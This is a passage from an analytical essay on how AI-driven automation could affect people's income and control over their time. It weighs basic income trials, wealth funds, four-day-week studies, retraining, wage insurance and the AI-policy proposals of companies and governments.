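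Drago and Laine reply that AI would bring a stronger version of the curse, because an oil state still needs people to run its army and offices, and oil eventually runs out. They are predicting a kind of state that has never existed, so the history of oil states can't confirm it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress slowed while states still needed people for some essential work, citizens would keep some leverage.

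If the state did not support them, people without savings would depend on what the owners of AI chose to give. Trammell and Patel argue that without a steeply progressive tax on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when AI replaced labour, or to their heirs. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a related argument in which everybody's investments grow at the same rate. The gap would then stay the same instead of widening, but people who started with nothing would still have nothing.

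A preference for human workers would not necessarily keep people in paid work. Drago and Laine agree that most parents would want a human teacher for their children, but parents without an income couldn't pay one, and a state that didn't need educated workers would have less reason to.

### What pensioners show

Retired people already live without paid work, and many have more control over their time than they ever had at work. British pensioners don't have to justify to an official how they spend their days. The government raises the state pension every year by the highest of price inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, calls this "triple lock" a terrible idea but notes that voters seem to love it.

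How much control over time a state payment allows depends heavily on its terms. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can require claimants to spend up to 35 hours a week looking for work. If the clerk received £300 a week on that condition, she would have 48 hours left, 14 fewer than in her present job. If she received £300 as a pension, she would have all 83. The state would pay her the same amount in both cases, so her control is reduced by the condition, not the source of the money.

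Pensioners also show that a legal right gives only partial protection. Between 2010 and 2020 Britain raised the age at which women could claim the state pension from 60 to 66, and many of the women affected said they learned of the change too late to plan for it. But women already receiving the pension kept it.

Today's pensioners depend on a working population that pays taxes and expects to retire in turn, so most voters have a reason to protect them. If paid work ended, almost all voters would live on public support. They would have more power than today's pensioners if elections still controlled the government, but less if Kulveit and colleagues are right that voting would come to matter less. Pensioners show that people can control their time without wages, but we can't infer from their example whether people would keep their legal rights once the state stopped needing their work.

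Cowen expects leisure to come mainly through longer retirement. He thinks AI is making ambitious people busier for now, because those who learn to use it early gain so much, and he expects them to work very hard for years before any "leisure dividend" arrives. If he is right, the first people to live without paid work would mostly be old enough to have pensions and savings, unlike a 23-year-old who couldn't find office work.

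### Is a wage any better?

Another reply to the dependence argument is that most workers don't control their time either. Freese points out that wage labour takes up time beyond the working day, through commuting, preparing, worrying and recovering. On Hägglund's view, the clerk is already unfree because she sells her hours, so losing the job could be a gain if she still had enough to live on.

This reply weakens the second premise, because workers who can't easily find another job have little power to refuse. Even a modest secure income would help them a good deal.

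Wages offer one protection that support from a single payer doesn't. Suppose 20 firms near the clerk need someone to do their accounts. If her employer starts demanding weekends, she can apply to the other 19. If the state is her only source of income and makes the same demand, she has no alternative unless she emigrates. Workers can also strike, whereas people who live on support have no labour to withhold. When workers can easily find another employer, state support therefore needs stronger legal safeguards than a job does.

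The dependence argument therefore applies to specific arrangements. People would lose control over their time if they had little capital of their own, their support was conditional or discretionary, and they had no effective way to challenge the payer. If none of these were true, an income without work would give most people more control than a job does.

### When companies want the freed hours

Other writers think people could keep their incomes and still lose their free time. Freese (2026), in *Capitalism wants your free time too*, argues that if people gained 20 hours a week, companies would immediately compete for those hours, as they already compete for people's screen time, clicks, purchases and anger. Spence adds that people may turn free time into more work through side businesses, and that social class affects who gets free time.

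The philosopher Adrian Johnston makes a similar case in *A coming age of leisure is a dangerous myth* (July 2026), arguing that technology companies depend on detailed control over people's free time. Users supply them with content, attention and AI training data, and because it feels like play, they don't notice that they are working for someone else without pay. Johnston also thinks mass unemployment would force a choice between letting people without jobs starve and no longer requiring people to have a job in order to eat.

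Theodor Adorno, a German philosopher, argued in a 1969 essay on free time that leisure had become an extension of work. In his view, people rested in order to work again, and the leisure industry sold them hobbies. But he also described a study of Germans who followed a royal wedding on television, many of whom enjoyed it while doubting that it mattered. He took this as a sign that the industry did not fully control how people thought. The French philosopher André Gorz warned in the 1980s that saved time could create a new class of servants if well-paid professionals hired poorer people to do their chores.

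Distraction differs from compulsion. If the clerk loses three hours to videos every evening, she can delete the app without asking permission or risking her rent. By the definition of control over one's time, she still has it, even if she uses it badly. If her manager demands the same three hours, she may lose her job if she refuses. Wanting her attention does not by itself give an advertiser that power.

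The distinction is less clear when people can't easily opt out. Johnston notes that people use their phones to organise work and family duties as well as to entertain themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect opting out to become harder as more conversation and culture passes through AI systems, because people who refuse to use them will lose contact with others. If the clerk needs an app to talk to her son's school, and the same app is designed to keep her scrolling, she can't leave it without losing that contact with the school. Heavy gamblers may also want to stop and find they can't.

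Johnston's version also partly conflicts with the dependence argument. Advertisers value people's attention because they have money to spend. If most people lost their wages and had no other income to replace them, their attention would be worth much less, though companies might still want their data. Companies have the most reason to compete for people's free hours when people are comfortably off, which is also when they are most able to refuse.

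### Would freedom still make sense?

The political theorist Jan Wasserziehr argues in *Can technical progress make us free?* (2026) that technology can't deliver freedom from labour, for two reasons. First, technical progress changes society in ways that keep raising the level of automation needed to free people from work. Second, automation would have to spread so far through human life that modern ideas of freedom would no longer make sense in the resulting world.

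The first step resembles Marx's remark that necessary work grows as people want more. A family in 1900 given a modern washing machine and tractor might have expected to be almost free from labour. Families now also want cars, medical scans and phones, and somebody has to make and maintain them. To end labour, machines might also have to take over activities outside production, such as bringing up children or looking after old people.

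History partly supports this step. The average worker's hours have fallen much less than output per hour has risen, but they have fallen, so people have taken some of the gains as free time. Wasserziehr's argument depends on the required level of automation rising until it covers most of life. If it rose more slowly, people might have short working weeks and keep their ideas of freedom.

The second step is open to a stronger objection. The idea of control over one's time would still make sense if nobody worked, as long as time was limited and other people could take it away. A woman whom the government locks in her house, for example, is unfree whether or not anyone has a job. Some other ideas would lose their meaning, just as "weekend" would mean little to people who had never had a working week, and freedom from paid work may be one of them.

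The step is more convincing if machines take over choosing as well as working. If a system planned the clerk's days, picked her friends and formed her opinions, all better than she would, she might never decide anything for herself. But we can say she has lost her freedom only if our concept of freedom still makes sense in her world. Wasserziehr's argument therefore works better as an objection to the promise that full automation will make us free than as support for the claim that it will take our freedom away.

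### Arendt's labouring society

Wasserziehr took inspiration from a remark in Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). Arendt distinguished labour, which meets life's recurring needs, from work, which makes lasting things, and from action, which people do together in public, as in politics. Lewicki (2019), in *The Problem of Idleness*, describes Arendt's fear that automation would free people from labour just when they no longer knew how to do anything else. According to Lewicki, Arendt was thinking mainly of computers replacing brainpower, though most automation in the 1950s replaced muscle.

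In Arendt's view, then, people had begun to lose their freedom long before machines took their jobs. Amor Mundi's *Machine-man and man-machines in the last stage of the laboring society* (2013) discusses a passage where she describes a society of job holders who need only function automatically and give up their individuality. The sociologist Gregor Fitzi explains there that such people have no access to freedom in the classical sense of taking part in politics. This worry differs from Wasserziehr's, because people who have forgotten an activity can learn it again.

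Lewicki's *problem of idleness*, the practical version of Arendt's fear, is that people who no longer needed jobs would probably fill their time with consumption. Unemployed and retired Americans spend long hours watching television, which gives this some support. But all of them grew up in a society organised around jobs, and many of the unemployed were short of money. Their habits don't show what people would do if their schools had prepared them for something other than a job.

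Lewicki argues that society should give people an income and also encourage art, politics and perhaps contemplation. He accepts that this means judging some ways of life better than others, which Rose's argument for free time avoids. Lewicki objects that a society built around jobs already pushes people in one direction, so an income alone wouldn't leave them with a neutral choice. But a government that followed his advice too eagerly could end up telling people how to spend the hours that automation had freed.

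### The post-work reply

People who hold the *post-work view* think society should aim to make paid work a small or optional part of life. *Fear and hope in an age of mass automation* names Nick Srnicek, Alex Williams and Paul Mason among the radical writers who welcome full automation for this reason. The philosopher John Danaher argues in his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia* that most jobs are bad for people, partly because employers have too much power over workers and work takes over so much of their time. He also takes seriously the risk that automation outside work could make people passive and distracted.

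The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, make the most optimistic case. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, while most people become much richer through income from investments, property and governments. They note that public social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10 per cent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent now. They doubt that the rich could block redistribution, since countries already tax high earners heavily to pay for it.

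Barnett and colleagues estimate that if GDP grew tenfold and US tax revenue grew with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. That would cost about $40 trillion, or roughly 13 per cent of the larger economy. But tax revenue wouldn't automatically grow with GDP, because most US federal revenue now comes from taxes on earnings, mainly wages, and they expect wages to collapse. The government would have to raise most of the money from the owners of capital instead.

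Barnett and colleagues' historical evidence also leaves the question of power open. They compare the end of paid work with the end of child labour, which became possible as families and governments grew richer over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Children gained years of education and play, but not much control over their hours, because parents and schools decide how they spend most of their time.

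Barnett and colleagues use Qatar as their model of shared wealth. Its citizens make up about 6 per cent of the workforce, receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. They imagine all of humanity in that position, with robots in place of Qatar's migrant workers. Qataris have a great deal of free time and money, but an emir rules them and appoints their legislature, so they have little power to stop a future ruler from withdrawing those benefits.

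Social spending has grown mostly in countries that still needed their workers, so we can't tell from its history whether it would keep growing if they didn't. Drago and Laine accept that AI could make everybody materially comfortable, but they say people should worry about whether any arrangement in which they have no power would last in the long run. Barnett and colleagues reply in effect that voters already have that power and have used it for a century. Both sides could be right about different countries, since a citizen of Norway is much better able to keep an income than a citizen of Equatorial Guinea.

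## What would keep people's time their own?

A policy protects people's control over their time if it replaces the income they lose, frees some of their hours and leaves them independent of whoever pays. No current proposal does all three well. A basic income that was enough to live on and hard to repeal would come closest, but it would be expensive. A shorter working week frees hours only for people with jobs. Retraining and wage insurance help people back into work without giving them more time.

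### Basic income

A *universal basic income* is a regular cash payment from the state to every individual, whatever their income and whether or not they look for work. How much lost income it replaces depends on what a country is willing to pay.

The United States has about 267 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion, or about 10 per cent of an economy of $31 trillion. That is slightly more than Social Security and Medicare cost together. Someone with no other income would still be in poverty, since the federal poverty line for a person living alone was $15,650 in 2025. Paying every adult that much would cost about $4.2 trillion.

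These totals overstate the burden, because most people would both pay for the scheme and receive money from it. If a flat tax of 10.3 per cent on all income paid for the $12,000, someone earning $40,000 would pay about $4,100 and end up about $7,900 better off. Someone earning $300,000 would pay $30,900 and end up $18,900 worse off, and people on about $116,000 would break even. The real rate would have to be higher, because no government manages to tax all income and some people would work less.

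In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) measured how much less people work when they receive regular payments. Their large US trial randomly assigned 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and a comparison group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was involved in OpenResearch, which designed the study, according to King's College London's *From innovation to inequality*.

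The money raised the average household's income by about 40 per cent. Recipients worked 1.4 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the time diaries show no increase in childcare, exercise or job search. Single parents, who tend to have the least time to spare, worked 2.8 fewer hours a week, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*.

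Recipients could have freed far more time than they did. At $15 an hour, the payment was worth just over 15 hours of work a week. They mostly spent the money, which suggests that many wanted what it bought more than they wanted time. But some had little choice, since 44 per cent of those in work at the start said they would prefer more or fewer hours than their job offered. Hours fell mostly because people didn't have a job, and only a little because people worked a shorter week. This fits Rose's argument that money gives people time mainly by letting them leave a job. The payments also had an end date, so giving up a good job would have been risky, and recipients looked harder for work in the final year.

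The trial gives little support to the hope that a basic income would force employers to offer better jobs. Recipients stayed out of work between jobs 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months, but they did not find better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out an average pay gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients' well-being rose in the first year and then fell back to the comparison group's level. However, an employer has little reason to improve a job when only one applicant in a thousand can afford to refuse it. Employers might behave differently if everyone could refuse, but a trial of this size can't test that.

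It can't test the effect on prices either. City AM's *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won't solve the AI jobs apocalypse* argues that people would spend the extra cash on services that depend on human contact, which could push up the prices of those services. That is plausible for care and teaching, which can't expand quickly, but less so for goods that AI makes cheap.

### Does an unconditional income make people independent?

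The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio argues that a basic income is not enough to protect freedom. In *The future of work* (2021), he, Txai Almeida and Jeroen van den Hoven propose that society as a whole deliberate about how AI develops, rather than only paying compensation to the people who lose from it. In *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* (2024), Santoni de Sio names three dangers: employers gain new ways to control their staff, people may lose control of their own decisions and responsibility for them, and governments and technology companies gain more power to steer political debate.

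Money helps most with the first danger. A basic income makes it easier for the clerk to leave a job where software times every invoice she handles, though her next employer may use the same software. A basic income doesn't change who decides what she reads before she votes. LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution* also objects that a basic income reduces workers to asking those who gain from automation for a share, when they could be helping to decide what firms automate.

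Republican philosophers reply that much depends on the legal form of the payment, and *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025) sets out their case. Under a basic income, no official would judge whether the clerk had looked hard enough for work. She would know before resigning that the money would arrive, and because it would go to her rather than her household, she wouldn't need her husband's goodwill either. Some republicans, such as Frank Lovett, would also put the payment in the constitution, so that a new majority couldn't simply vote it away.

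This is a good answer to the worry that whoever pays can set the terms, as long as governments obey their constitutions. It is a weaker answer to Santoni de Sio, because a right to an income does not give people a say over technology. Critics point out that even inside the workplace, an employer can keep wide powers over staff who are free to leave. *Freedom, exit and basic income* accepts this but distinguishes eliminating domination from reducing it or softening its effects. A basic income could reduce domination and soften its effects without eliminating it.

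Another problem is how far a person's income would fall, because workers who lose their jobs compare the payment with their old wage as well as with the poverty line. In 2022, unemployment benefits in the average OECD country replaced 65 per cent of take-home pay for a single person on two-thirds of the average wage, two months after losing a job. In Denmark they replaced 78 per cent. The clerk earns £576 a week. At the OECD rate she would get £374 a week, but if a £300 basic income had replaced unemployment insurance, she would get £74 less. If her mortgage takes most of her pay, she may agree to work weekends for fear of that drop in income, even though she would never go hungry.

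Insurance would give her more money than a basic income but much less time if it came with the 35 hours of job search a week that Universal Credit can require. The two schemes work better together, with a basic income that nobody can refuse her and insurance on top for a limited period.

### Shared ownership of capital

People who own enough capital don't have to rely on tax-funded payments. A government can help people acquire capital through a public wealth fund, which invests on behalf of all citizens, or by giving each person their own investment account.

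The best-known dividend of this kind, from Alaska's oil fund, is small. In 2019 each resident received $1,606, or about $31 a week. Norway's much larger fund could pay about $230 a week, but the government spends the money through its budget instead.

A fund earning 4 per cent a year would need $300,000 per adult, or $80 trillion in total, to pay every American adult $12,000 a year. That is more than two and a half times what the US economy produces in a year. If AI raised returns to 20 per cent, $16 trillion would be enough. A fund could replace wages only if a country had started saving decades earlier or if AI made capital extraordinarily profitable. Workers would also need the fund most in the second case.

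Individual accounts have the same problem of scale. Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposes giving every American one, beginning with young people entering work and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Holders could withdraw money for retraining or moving, and the accounts could be partly funded with shares in AI companies. An account that started with $1,000 and grew by 5 per cent a year would hold about $7,000 after 40 years, enough to yield $280 a year. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would grow too slowly to make up for near-term job losses.

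Shares in AI companies would act as a kind of insurance for a clerk, because they should rise in value if AI replaces her. But most of the profits from past technologies went to businesses that didn't develop them, so shares in the whole economy would probably insure her better. Having her own account would also make her more independent than relying on a national fund, since a government can cut a dividend more easily than it can confiscate savings. But she could spend all the money in her account on a course at 45 and have nothing left at 50.

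### Shorter working weeks

In what campaigners call a four-day week, staff keep all their pay, work 80 per cent of their hours and try to produce as much as before, which requires 25 per cent more output per hour. This differs from part-time work, which cuts pay, and from squeezing the same hours into fewer days.

The largest study of the four-day week appeared in July 2025. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that it followed 2,896 people at 141 companies in six countries, including the United States, Canada and Britain. Each company spent about eight weeks reorganising, for example by dropping unnecessary meetings. Six months after the change, employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health than they had two weeks before it. The gains were still there a year after the start,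 and over 90 per cent of the companies kept the shorter week.

The companies had volunteered, so they were probably the ones best able to manage with fewer hours. The study compared them with companies that had shown interest but not taken part, according to Gizmodo's *New study bolsters public health case for a four-day work week*. That is better than no comparison, but whatever made those firms drop out may also affect their staff's well-being. Employees rated themselves, and wanting to keep their extra day off may have influenced their answers. The study didn't measure company-wide productivity. The decision to continue suggests that managers were satisfied, but managers at a typical firm might not be.

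Other trials have gone less smoothly. Fortune's *Most U.K. companies that took part in the world's largest 4-day workweek* (2024) describes a pilot for 300 Hungarian employees of Deutsche Telekom, where the early benefits faded over 18 months and staff became less efficient. In the UK trial named in the title, only 11 per cent of employees worked in manufacturing or construction, where output depends more on running machines. In Portugal's government-funded pilot, more than 1,000 workers at 41 companies cut their hours by 13.7 per cent, according to Henley Business School's *Results from Portugal's government-backed 4-day week trial released*. That is about five and a half hours of a 40-hour week, which is less than a full day.

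More than one trial has found these health benefits. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of studies in which staff worked fewer hours for full pay, found better work-life balance in all 11 studies that measured it and better mental health in 9 of 11. Results for general health were mixed, with clear gains in 7 of 12.

AI does not yet save enough time for a four-day week. American workers save about 53 minutes a week on average, and a day off takes eight hours. But in jobs where software does most of the work, a firm could divide the remaining work among its staff. Suppose the building-supplies firm's ten clerks have 160 hours of work a week between them once software handles the invoices. The firm can keep four clerks on 40 hours each or all ten on 16, close to Keynes's 15-hour week. If it pays all ten their old wages, it saves nothing on wages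 and also has to pay for the software, so it won't have a reason to choose this unless a union, a law or a subsidy gives it a reason.

Autonomy's *AI as threat or friend to workers?* (2026) suggests using the gains from AI to fund a four-day week or a basic income, so that people could refuse work that doesn't help them live as they want. Autonomy is a think tank that campaigns for shorter hours and has also evaluated trials of them. A shorter week gives workers extra time more directly than the other policies in this debate. It doesn't help people without a job, and an employer that grants it voluntarily can take it back, as Deutsche Telekom did. An hours limit in law or in a union contract would be harder to withdraw.

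### Retraining, wage insurance and guaranteed jobs

Most governments would rather help displaced workers find new jobs than support them without work. Some kinds of retraining do this better than others. Anthropic's framework, which reviews the research, reports mixed results for traditional government programmes and significant income gains from short courses tied to particular employers and industries. Career counselling and help with job search raise earnings modestly. As an AI company, Anthropic has an interest in showing that workers can adapt, but its framework includes discouraging results and says retraining may fail if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour.

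The benefits of retraining come over years, so a clerk who spends a year learning to be a payroll analyst needs that job to last. If AI becomes able to do payroll analysis while she is studying, she has lost the year. Training for care work or the building trades carries less of this risk, but it may mean starting at the bottom of a lower-paid job.

*Wage insurance* pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If the clerk moves from £30,000 to £24,000 and the insurance covers half the gap, she receives £3,000 a year for a limited time. According to Anthropic, US evidence suggests that wage insurance gets people back to work sooner and pays for itself through higher tax receipts and lower unemployment benefits, while studies from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. It reduces the lasting loss of earnings after a layoff, but only for people who find work.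 It also gives people a reason to accept a worse job quickly.

Under a *job guarantee*, the state offers paid work to anyone who wants it. This would replace a wage, and it would suit people who miss the structure and status of a job better than a cheque would, but it would free no hours. It would also give the state, as employer of last resort, power over the time of people with nowhere else to go. It could make everybody else more independent, because a clerk who can always get a public job at a decent wage has less to fear from a private manager. Anthropic proposes the milder step of public spending on jobs in care, teaching and similar fields that already lack staff.

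### Steering AI towards helping workers

Governments could also try to influence which work AI takes over. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in a 2026 paper, *Steering Technological Progress*, that it can be better to slow or redirect a technology if it causes large losses and governments can compensate people only imperfectly.

Suppose software saves a firm £10,000 a year for each clerk it replaces and costs each clerk £8,000 a year in lost income. If the state can take £8,000 from the firm and give it to the clerk, neither is worse off, and there is no reason to hold the software back. But if taxes discourage investment and officials make mistakes, so that getting £8,000 to the clerk costs the economy £16,000, it would be better to keep the clerk in the job.

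Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson go further in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. They want AI that makes workers more capable, and their proposed reforms include training and breaking up the largest technology companies. They reject a basic income as "defeatist" because it assumes that work will disappear, although governments could still protect it. They also cite studies in which people gave up a considerable amount of money to keep working instead of living on transfers.

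David Spencer, an economist at Leeds, objects that this preserves work when technology could reduce it. In *Envisioning the Future of Work* (2026), he argues that Acemoglu and Johnson treat work as good in itself, while post-work writers make the opposite mistake and treat it as meaningless. Whether work is good depends on how people organise it, and technology could make it both shorter and better. On this view, a policy that kept the clerk typing invoices for 24 hours a week, with better software to help her, would protect her wage but waste her time.

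History partly supports Spencer, since Americans' working week has barely changed since 1970 even though most people who wanted a job usually had one. But workers won shorter hours mainly when they were in demand and their unions were strong. If steering keeps employers dependent on workers, it also preserves the power they would need to demand a shorter week. It would protect citizens' influence over the state for the same reason.

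The practical difficulty is greater than the philosophical one. A firm can often use the same product to help its clerks or to replace them, so a government would have to influence how firms use AI as well as what developers build. Cochrane doubts that policymakers know enough to steer, and there is more reason for that doubt when they must steer thousands of offices rather than a few laboratories.

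### What companies and governments have proposed

Anthropic's framework links its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, it proposes the capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants and tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles instead of dismissing them. At about 10 per cent, it proposes extending unemployment insurance automatically and supports rules that slow the pace at which firms displace workers. If unemployment passed all historical peaks, the options would include a basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes, including levies on AI use, but Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case.

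The measures that would cost AI companies most therefore come last, only after millions of people have lost their jobs. Accounts that hold AI shares would also give voters a stake in the companies' success. Anthropic wants any limits on displacement to bind every firm equally. This is sensible, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals, but it would also protect Anthropic's own position.

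Unemployment is a risky trigger for a response, because in Korinek and colleagues' model it can stay low while knowledge workers' pay collapses. The framework also recommends watching wages, the labour share and the number of people who have left the workforce, but it sets no threshold for any of them.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper proposing a public wealth fund, dividends for citizens, taxes on robots, a four-day week and safety nets that expand automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The paper also calls for faster expansion of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI needs that expansion for its data centres. Altman called the paper a starting point, and the same month he said he believed in a basic income less than he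 used to. By June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing whom to fund for further work.

Governments have done much less than either company suggests. Portugal paid for its four-day pilot. Scotland tested a 32-hour week at full pay in two public bodies, in a pilot due to end in November 2025, according to the Scottish Government's *Four day working week pilot*. The US government has begun putting money into capital accounts for newborns, who will not reach working age until the 2040s.
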